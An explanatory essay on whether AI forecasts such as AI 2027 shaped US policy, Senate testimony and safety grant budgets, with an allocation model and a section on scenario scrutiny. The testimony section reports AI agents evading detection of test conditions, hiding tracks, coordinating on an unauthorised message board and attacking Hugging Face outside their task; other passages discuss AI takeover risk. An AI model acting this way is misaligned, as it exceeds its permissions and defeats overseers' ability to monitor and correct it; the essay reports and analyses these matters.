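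Vance was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He said that people in the 1970s had predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there were now more tellers than before, doing somewhat different work. Truck drivers, he suggested, might get more sleep, spend more of their time on the last mile of delivery and earn higher wages. Douthat remarked that this was slow compared with other people's predictions, and Vance agreed, saying he thought it was "a relatively slow pace of change".

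He worried about "pretty much everything noneconomic". He thought dating apps had already made it harder for young men and women to talk to each other, and he feared that millions of teenagers would form relationships with chatbots built to keep them hooked. He had discussed this with the Pope that day. He also said people might very soon wake up in a world without cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account was safe and AI had made communications equipment in space hostile or useless.

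Vance then added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name AI 2027, but he almost certainly meant it, since Kokotajlo had been the previous guest and had come to discuss the scenario. Axios later reported as fact that Vance had read it. Marcus slightly overstated what happened when he wrote that the vice-president had mentioned it by name.

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the American government could pause, given the arms race, if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He then said he thought the Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI.

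This is good evidence that Vance read the scenario, but the evidence that he adopted its ideas is weak. AI 2027 depends above all on fast change, and Vance expected change to be fairly slow. His own list of dangers left out AI systems that deceive their makers, which is the central danger in the story. Douthat brought up loss of control and the phrase "arms race" in his question. Vance's answer does match the dilemma that the committee in AI 2027 faces, with a Chinese rival two months behind, but he could have got that view of China from almost anyone in Washington.

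### Did the scenario help or hurt the case for a pause?

The critic SE Gyges took Vance's answer as evidence that AI 2027 had backfired and that readers in government had received it as a warning about losing to China. If it was meant to make the White House treat a pause as a serious option, SE Gyges argued, it had failed completely, because Vance went straight from the idea of a pause to the danger of Chinese supremacy. SE Gyges blamed the storytelling because the thriller about spies and rival data centres takes up so much of the text that it obscures the safety argument. Only American AI ever turns out to be safe in the story, so a reader could conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same task.

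Defenders of the scenario replied that this was the wrong comparison. Officials in Washington had been thinking about great-power competition with China for more than a decade, and they approached almost any new technology by asking how America could stay ahead. AI 2027 didn't create that habit. Given that background, the defenders saw it as a gain that a vice-president would even discuss a pause as conceivable, and that he responded with a reasonable question about whether China would join in. thezvi was also encouraged, and treated the answer as an opening bid, as if Vance had said he would pause if it were necessary and China did too.

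Vance asked what China would do and left the question open, and the conditional offer is thezvi's own generous reading. But the China argument was much older than AI 2027, so the scenario can't be the reason Vance knew it. SE Gyges is more convincing about what the scenario offers a reader who already accepts that argument. China doesn't stop in either ending. In the slowdown ending, America can risk a delay only after the president has given OpenBrain its domestic rivals' computing power. A reader worried about China could conclude that a pause requires a bigger lead first, which is an argument for speeding up now.

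Still, both sides are drawing a large conclusion from a few spoken sentences. To show that AI 2027 moved Vance towards a pause or away from one, we would need his answer to the same question from before he read it. The later evidence doesn't help much. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that, in an interview with a Christian podcaster that year, he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, objected to a burial ceremony for a retired model and called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". He had also told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans must make decisions over life and death. These concerns continue the social and moral ones he raised in Rome, and the Axios report doesn't mention a pause or an AI takeover.

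The administration's decisions are more informative, and they ran counter to the scenario's warnings. In the summer of 2025, a few months after Vance read AI 2027, the White House issued its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's account, the plan aimed at "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology, and called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and reducing state regulation. Vance, the most senior official known to have read AI 2027, may have argued privately for a different approach, but the administration's public decision was to speed up AI development.

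### The call for a Manhattan Project

The strongest claim that a forecast changed an official document concerns Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* argued that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI before the Chinese Communist Party, and predicted that the American government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent its annual report to the leaders of Congress. The commission investigates how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, according to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

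The commission's top recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across cognitive work. The journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, which quoted the recommendation in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called this a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

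Many people who follow AI safety thought Aschenbrenner had influenced the commission's proposal. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a forum discussion from the days after publication, one commenter thought his essay had probably been influential. Another held the effective altruism community partly responsible, saying it had shaped his thinking and given him his mentors. A third objected that the background work predated his involvement. These were informed guesses by people who knew the milieu, and their only evidence was that the essay came first and the two texts were similar.

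The resemblance is real, but the idea was circulating long before 2024. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America was unprepared for Chinese competition and recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, policy circles in Washington took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. An official could therefore have assembled the whole argument for a crash programme without reading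 Aschenbrenner.

The commission had already taken up the subject at a hearing on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay appeared. USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) records an opening statement by Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners. Transformer describes Helberg, who later joined the State Department, as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company that had pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The technology chapter of the annual report, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens with the claim that a lead in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power. The reasoning is the same as in Situational Awareness, but it covers emerging technologies in general.

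*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national programme to build superintelligence could protect itself from sabotage, cites the commission's annual report, a social media post by Ivanka Trump and Situational Awareness on a single page of its notes. This shows that people thinking about such a programme in 2025 saw the essay and the recommendation as connected. It can't show what the commissioners had read in 2024, though a reference in the commission's own notes or a commissioner's recollection would. Establishing the third level would require a draft from before June 2024 without the recommendation, or a participant who remembered the essay changing minds. Without such evidence, influence on the commission is plausible but undocumented.

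Journalists have traced other decisions more closely. *Wired* followed the export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips, back to several people who had worked together at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and in the White House science office. As Transformer retells it, one of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford and had worked for Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, advised on technology in the White House. In this case the names, the posts and the decision are all known. It suggests that ideas about AGI have affected policy more reliably through people who took government jobs than through essays sent in from outside. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at the think tank.)

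The commission's recommendation was also only advice, and a programme of this kind would still need a law and an appropriation. Axios (2025), which spoke to two commissioners in February 2025, described the annual report as a roadmap for Congress and saw a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China. But several officials in the new administration didn't believe that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined victory in the race as a world that runs on American technology. That goal favours exporting chips and software, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories.

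### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired it, and Andy Kim was the senior Democrat. Kokotajlo published his five-minute statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026). He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and he didn't mention AI 2027.

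His testimony to the senators still contained the scenario's ideas, including the argument in its story of Agent-4. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research. AIs already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and he put the chance that they would be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Humans, who now manage AI workers, would become something like a board of directors for a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. They would also find it harder to notice that a system had the wrong goals, he argued, because AIs increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are becoming skilled enough at hacking to cover their tracks.

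He illustrated it with a real incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Kokotajlo put the swarm at about a thousand. He said the agents knew they were acting outside their assigned task and went ahead anyway, although they had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. An automated research company would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

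Kokotajlo asked for far more transparency. He said there had been several rogue swarms, including one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but METR could investigate only one incident, with only six days on the premises. He compared this to inspecting a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for this research. Cutting that share to 10%, for example, would slow the race and leave more for safety work and customers.

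Kokotajlo's testimony put his scenario's way of thinking on the congressional record, but the second level of influence requires a senator to reason with the same ideas and to have got them from him. Two readers who admired the testimony commented under the statement. One was astonished by how many politicians were now "saying the thing". The other, who had watched the hearing, reported that Hawley thought it critical to make AI companies clearly liable for the harm they cause, and that Kokotajlo considered this necessary but not sufficient. A senator could favour liability without any view about superintelligence, since legislators also use it for cars and medicines.

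### Other reasons for the attention in 2026

By the time of the hearing, officials had many reasons to worry about AI that were unrelated to a story from the previous year. The order of events helps to tell some of them apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The AI Futures Project publishes AI 2027 |
| May 2025 | Vance says he has read it |
| Summer 2025 | The AI Action Plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers |
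| By early June 2026 | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing of the most advanced models, and two House members have an AI bill |
| 9 July 2026 | Axios describes an administration that has just come round to AI safety |
| Mid-July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 30 September 2026 | Kokotajlo testifies |

The Hugging Face attack can't explain what happened in June, because it came a few days after Axios wrote that the administration had "just" come round to AI safety. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported on a bill by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and on the president's order, which set up a voluntary system for evaluating new models and giving the government early access to them. Officials had also reportedly discussed taking stakes in the large AI companies.

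AI 2027 came early enough to have contributed, but the order on testing came more than a year later, and the government moved in the opposite direction in the meantime. Progress in AI fits the dates better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. At about the same time, the company called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, because AI might soon be improving itself. An official who hears this from a company that would lose money in a pause has a strong reason to pay attention, even without a scenario.

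More warnings came from inside the industry during the year. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In his testimony, Kokotajlo said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", though in his view they had yet to do it. He also quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations of their work. Selsam's account gave senators first-hand evidence about the present, whereas AI 2027 could only predict that something similar would happen.

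The attack probably explains a good deal about the September hearing, because it gave senators more reason to hear views that Kokotajlo already largely held. In July, when his group published its plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, he told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Less than three months later he explained a similar view to a Senate subcommittee, and he referred to the attack throughout his statement.

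These causes may also have worked together. Someone who had read about AIs coordinating without their makers' knowledge could have understood the news from Hugging Face faster than someone who took it for an ordinary software fault, and the event would have made the story seem more credible. The people who raised the alarm inside the companies may have read the scenario too. In 2025 the AI Futures Project listed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who had reacted positively to it. If so, the scenario's influence would be real but very hard to detect, because an official would remember the attack or the warning and not the text that had prepared someone to take it seriously. Interviewers could test this idea by asking congressional staff what they had read before July 2026 and how they first interpreted the attack. They would need to ask soon, before hindsight changes the answers.

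## How beliefs about timing enter grant budgets

A grant-maker has to divide a sum of money, and any division implies some view of when powerful AI will arrive. A two-year research project can still help if AGI comes in 2029, but a university course whose first students graduate in 2033 cannot. Beliefs about timing therefore affect budgets even at foundations that never write down a date. The size of this effect depends on how much the money could achieve under each timeline, which people arguing about dates often leave out.

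### A rule for dividing the money

Suppose a funder with budget B supports two kinds of work. Short-timeline work is useful only if AGI arrives within a few years, and long-timeline work only if AGI arrives later. The funder assigns probability p to short timelines and spends x on short-timeline work.

Returns diminish, because a sensible funder makes the best grants first. A common way to model this is to let the benefit grow with the logarithm of spending, so that going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. Let S measure how much good each such doubling does if timelines turn out to be short, and L how much it does for long-timeline work if they turn out to be long. The expected benefit is then

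p × S × ln(x) + (1 − p) × L × ln(B − x)

At the best division, the last dollar does equal good on both sides, since otherwise it would help to move a dollar across. The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, so at that point

p × S / x = (1 − p) × L / (B − x)

and rearranging gives

x / B = p × S / (p × S + (1 − p) × L)

For any number of timelines, each timeline's share of the budget is proportional to its probability times the value of the work done for it. The figures below are invented to illustrate this rule.

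| Probability of short timelines | Value of short-timeline work, compared with long | Share for short-timeline work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Equal | 30% |
| 30% | Three times | 56% |
| 50% | Three times | 75% |
| 30% | Half | 18% |
| 50% | Half | 33% |

A scenario would usually affect this calculation by changing the probability. Suppose that reading AI 2027 raises a funder's estimate of the probability of short timelines from 30% to 50%. If the funder thinks short-timeline work is worth three times as much as long-timeline work, the share of the budget for short-timeline work rises from 56% to 75%, or by $1.9 million in a budget of $10 million. If the funder thinks it is worth half as much, the increase is $1.6 million, and most of the budget still goes to long-timeline work. A scenario can also change the value term by persuading the funder that a particular piece of work would matter a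 great deal.

The size of the shift depends on how fast returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, doubling spending halves the good done by the next dollar. If doubling spending reduces that good by only about 30%, because plenty of strong projects are waiting, the same change of belief raises the share from 62% to 90%. If the reduction is three-quarters, because good projects soon run out, the share rises only from 53% to 63%.

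Much of what funders support is useful no matter when AGI arrives. A funder who sets aside 60% of the budget for such work has only 40% left to divide by timeline. Raising one timeline's share of that remainder from 56% to 75% shifts about 7.5% of the whole budget. Two funders can therefore disagree sharply about dates and still make mostly the same grants.

### How much is short-timeline work worth?

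People who want more funding for work on short timelines often argue that such work is more valuable if timelines are short, however likely that is. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note from the research group Forethought, examines this claim. It uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline is the true one, which is the value term in the rule above, and leaves probabilities aside. In its short, medium and long timelines, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, respectively.

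Funders have good reasons to give extra weight to short timelines. Fewer people will have worked on the danger by 2027 than by a later date, so each contribution counts for more. The risk of AI systems seizing control is probably higher if progress is fast, so there is more risk to reduce. Many safety researchers also work at or with today's leading AI companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

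However, resources grow over time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff in this field, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Researchers would understand the problem better by then, and slower AI progress might leave a period in which funders could pay for AI systems to do safety research. But governments and other donors would also have had more time to get involved, so each grant might make less difference.

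Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, which may depend on timing. Two people at Forethought estimated the chances that a world that had avoided takeover would also avoid other disasters, such as fewer than twenty people controlling nearly all its resources, or a pandemic engineered with AI. They multiplied these chances to get a value for the future on a scale from 0 to 1.

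| Research fully automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both estimates peak in 2035. The 2027 figure is lower mainly because of extreme concentration of power, and the 2045 figure mainly because China and other authoritarian governments have more influence. On these numbers, someone trying to prevent takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if they could remove at least 29% more risk in 2027 than in 2035 under the first estimate, or 54% more under the second. For work on 2027 to be worth three times as much as work on 2035, as in the invented example, it would have to remove roughly four to five times as much risk.

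The estimates aren't very reliable. They differ by a factor of four or five for the two earlier dates, and the estimators say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first with a slightly different model or on another day. But they are still right that a funder who counts only how much risk a grant removes has left out half of the calculation.

Forethought concludes that which AI timelines people should plan for depends on what they can contribute. Experienced researchers and policy people who can start now probably do the most good by preparing for short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, when new groups have no time to hire and train staff. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, Forethought tentatively favours timelines like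 2045, since humanity is then more likely to survive and benefit from the work.

The advice to funders applies only to very rich ones, since a donor with $50,000 can find a good project this month and spend the money in time. Funders also can't always postpone work that matters mainly if advanced AI arrives late. Building up AI safety research in China, for example, would take many years, so anyone who wants it to exist in 2035 has reason to start now.

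### Biological Anchors and the charge against Open Philanthropy

The best-known dispute over timing and grants concerns a forecast whose timeline now looks too long. Ajeya Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In September 2020 she posted a draft model, later known as Biological Anchors, that forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. The term means software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

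Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* describes Cotra's method. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network that performs as much. She adjusted that figure for better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets, and estimated when someone could afford the training run, with a median of about 2050.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's model came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the figure turned out to be about 200%. Over ten years, that is the difference between a 14-fold and a 59,000-fold improvement. By 2022 she had moved her median forecast to 2040.

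AI 2027 may draw on the same model. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critical essay from 2026, notes that Kokotajlo praised Cotra's work and allegedly called it the basis of his own forecast. He replaced the biological estimates with his own figure for the computing power AGI needs. If that is right, similar methods produced both a median forecast of around 2050 and a scenario set in 2027.

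Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks Open Philanthropy's long AI timelines did real damage. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he charged that the foundation and its allies had reasoned badly in arriving at a median of 30 years or more and a chance of AI ruin below 10%, and had let these mistaken beliefs control funding. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI should expect the foundation to judge its applications on roughly these views. He compared the foundation to a passenger in an expensive suit who announces that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week while others are shouting for the lifeboats.

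He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had real power over funding before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Several people who had worked at or with the foundation answered in the comments under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One agreed that the foundation's beliefs around 2020 were roughly as he described, but thought they had little effect on technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to act on short timelines, where they have more influence. This commenter had once asked a staff member what the foundation believed, but the staff member declined to say, so that grantees wouldn't shape their work to fit.

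The person who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 gave the fullest reply. They had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and considered anything from 10% to 50% ample reason for urgency. They had also spent a lot of time considering what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years. They now put the chance of arrival by about 2031 above 50%, and accept that their old estimate may have been bad. But they think people can make good decisions despite a poor forecast. They recall that the people with the shortest timelines wanted more alignment research, less policy work and faster spending for its own sake, and think that following this advice would often have made things worse.

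Another commenter believed that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years. This is weak evidence that the foundation valued that work more highly. Someone whose median is 30 years away gives those timelines half of the probability, so the rule assigns them half of the budget even if the work is worth no more there. The 2036 figure is stronger evidence, because the rule assigns half of the money to a timeline with a 10% chance only if work for it is worth nine times as much as work for all the later dates.

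The foundation did reason in roughly this way. The same commenter quoted a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, said that a chance above 10% within 20 years was important to how highly the foundation ranked AI. Its current chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the early decision similarly in an interview reported by Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying that a low probability of a very big outcome justified the attention. Neither statement shows how the foundation divided its budget, but both are evidence against the idea that a late median forecast ruled out spending on the possibility of earlier dates.

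Documents from the time suggest that Cotra's date played a smaller role than Yudkowsky says. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to circulate the results widely because they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". A few months later, the foundation's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* used her definition of transformative AI but referred only to "the coming decades". It attributed the large swings in yearly governance spending to available staff time and the opportunities that arose.

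The foundation also said it often couldn't tell whether a policy goal, such as tighter regulation, would make catastrophe more or less likely. No forecast of dates could have resolved this uncertainty. In its example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the expected value to 20. Such uncertainty can matter more to a funding decision than a considerable disagreement about timelines.

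Cotra's later research addressed spending more directly. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in early 2021, she wrote that she was trying to work out how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. A foundation that knew this could decide whether to make a grant now or keep the money for something better.

The replies did not satisfy Yudkowsky. He argued that a funder who tells researchers the danger is probably remote, but pays them to write about it just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. This objection is stronger than the one about amounts, because a budget can give short timelines their proper share and still fund the wrong work for them. He also complained that when the foundation ran a contest for criticism of its views, it gave all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk.

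The public record may understate how seriously people took early dates. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation said they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would hear that AI was important and not that it was dangerous. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from memory, and everyone involved has past positions to defend. Cotra's forecast probably influenced the foundation's outlook more than it determined its grants, judging by what those involved have made public.

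### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its spending on AI has grown rapidly since. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the person who leads its grant-making in both areas. The AI column covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations).

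| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The portfolio more than doubled in 2025, while the foundation's total giving grew by a little over 50%, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

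The foundation's head of AI grants gives two reasons for the urgency, one of which is shorter timelines. Like many experts, the grantmaker now expects transformative AI sooner, and attributes this to rapid gains in capability, AI that can write software by itself, the leading companies' revenue growth and daily use of the technology, but not to any scenario. The grantmaker also writes that people who took short timelines seriously look "increasingly correct". AI 2027 certainly took them seriously, but the grantmaker credits such people with having been right, without saying that they changed the grantmaker's mind.

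The author's other reason is that much more money may be coming. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, and Smith cites an estimate that this could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to be ready to use such sums. It values a dollar now more than a dollar in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. That argument holds even if AGI is twenty years away. Biosecurity grants have also grown about as fast as AI grants, so a change in AI timelines need not explain the whole increase.

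In 2025 Claire Zabel, one of the foundation's senior staff, set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams divide the field by subject and hedge across timelines. The foundation has not published the share of its budget that each approach receives, so outsiders can't tell what probability and value the division implies. The post expresses uncertainty about the dates and describes most of the work as worth doing even under long timelines. If that is right, the allocation rule doesn't affect most of the billion dollars.

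The change is easier to see in how Coefficient Giving makes its grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. The foundation also approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. By contrast, the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, funds work that is useful on almost any timeline.

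Staff time limits the foundation's spending more than money does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, estimates that one new grant-maker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. It also reports that as their timelines shortened, the AI teams put more effort into finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, and closed an open call for proposals because they couldn't do both. The foundation says it did this because nobody was sending it good applications for the missing work. The choice is surprising given the shorter timelines, since a new organisation has to hire people before it produces anything.

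The staff shortage supports Forethought's view that rich funders will struggle to spend well on very short timelines. One commenter disputed the shortage, naming five established groups that could each use another $10 million. The post's author replied that some such groups were waiting in a queue, some wanted other donors, and some could use the money well but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard.

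Beliefs about AI timelines may now affect budgets for causes unrelated to AI. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave about $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a commentary on the gift, concludes that "AI wealth and short AI timelines" are helping to set the budgets for bednets and vitamins. This is the commentator's inference. The foundation didn't mention AI wealth directly, but it referred to future funding that depends on "extremely volatile assets" and said that AI's potential to transform global health had affected its decision.

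The gift makes Coefficient Giving's totals hard to reconcile. The Next Web (2026) reports that the foundation expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to GiveWell's charities. Adding the more than $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity to GiveWell's share brings the total above $2 billion. The figures may count multi-year grants differently, since money promised in one year can be paid over several. The AI figure counts commitments, so it does not show how much safety groups will spend in 2026.

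### Grants to the people who write scenarios

Some funding results directly from scenarios, though the sums are far smaller. In 2025 the AI Futures Project asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to continue its work until the end of 2026 and hire up to five more people. By September it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The fund also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations.

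These grants came after AI 2027 had made the group well known, and the group presented the scenario as the main example of its work. The large donors' reasons aren't public. They may have liked the scenario, its authors, or the plan to run more tabletop exercises. Several smaller donors thanked the group for AI 2027 in their comments, and one valued having something definite to discuss with friends, family and colleagues. A funder can support a scenario without accepting its dates. Neel Nanda donated although the scenario was much faster than he expected. He found it "scarily plausible" and called his donation a bet on the team's judgement.

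The two large sums total $4.49 million, about 1.3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. They also paid for more forecasting, and are not evidence that donors shifted other grants towards work that assumes short timelines.

Alexander cited AI 2027 as a reason for a smaller grant. He runs a grant programme through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and announced the latest awards there in October 2025 in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). He chose 42 of 654 applications, including one for $30,000 from Bengusu Ozcan's team at the Centre for Future Generations to explain AI scenarios to European policy-makers. He wrote that AI 2027's reception in the United States had been encouraging. He co-wrote the scenario, so he was judging the reception of his own work.

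The grant helped fund the centre's five contrasting scenarios, which the project's funding page, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, distinguishes from "single-narrative approaches". According to the centre's final account of July 2026, the grant was €25,613 after fees and currency conversion, and all but about €600 of the spending went on four months of an analyst's salary. The team updated the scenarios, linked them to measures such as unemployment, and briefed officials from the European Commission and national governments.

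The same round included an odder grant that grew out of the scenario. Some critics worry that stories about dangerous AI will end up in training data and teach AI systems to behave that way. Alexander and the rest of the AI Futures Project had written a sceptical reply, joking that if this were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Aaron Silverbook applied to produce them and received $5,000 for the computing power to generate about five thousand novels.

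## How writing out a scenario changes policy proposals

After AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, spent most of a year writing a scenario about what governments ought to do. It expected the writing to improve its policies as well as advertise them. The group's reasoning, set out in its 2025 blog post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, is that many proposals for handling AGI sound sensible until someone tries to write down a plausible series of events in which they make the world better.

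### How scenario scrutiny works

The writer takes a proposal, describes how a government adopts it, and asks after each event what happens next. The writer also checks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If China would gain by cheating on a treaty, the writer has China cheat or explains why it doesn't.

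Writing out a scenario can show that a proposal doesn't specify what would happen. Few people object to the "democratic, multinational development of AGI", but a person who calls for it may be unable to say who would build the system or decide what it does. A scenario can also show that retraining programmes may only help temporarily. Displaced workers found new kinds of jobs after earlier waves of automation, but in a scenario where AI does all office work, accountants move into manual trades and AI researchers then develop robots that can do those jobs too.

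The group also quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI, which leaves open what America would do after winning. If America won by a year, it could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence, or enjoying the growth until China caught up.

A plan that passes this test may still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring builders who bid for a contract to submit a blueprint and structural calculations. These aren't enough to win the contract, but the client can use them to reject designs for buildings that would collapse.

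Planners also have to take the results of an exercise seriously. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 about a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the real Americans didn't know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and they attacked in much the same way as the officer had.

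Few people in AI policy test their own proposals by writing out a scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggests that advocates avoid testing a favourite policy because they may find faults they would have to admit, and avoid testing a rival's because it takes a lot of work and wins few arguments. The effort of writing a scenario is probably another reason. The group says even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, but its own took six authors and more than a dozen supplements.

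### A pause that nobody could check

While drafting a scenario, the AI Futures Project's writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They then noticed that neither country would be able to tell whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The group says this also changed its current policy priorities.

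A list of recommendations can include both a pause and research on verification without saying when either should happen. Giving them dates in a scenario shows that the research has to begin years before the negotiations, when there is no treaty to justify the expense. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The expense is modest. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's July 2026 interview, puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus between 0.1% and 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

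A scenario may not have been the only way to expose the gap. Arms control negotiators have argued about inspections for decades, and one of them might have raised the problem in the first meeting. An ordinary project plan with dates might also have revealed it. But the writers had been thinking about such a treaty for some time, and they report that they saw the difficulty only when they had to write the next event.

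### Liability law in a fast world and a slow one

The AI Futures Project's other worked example tests a liability law, which would give AI companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm their systems cause. The example places the law in the world of AI 2027, at the point where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and give up the lead to DeepCent. A law passed in 2026 might have kept some risky products off the market, but it does little to change this choice.

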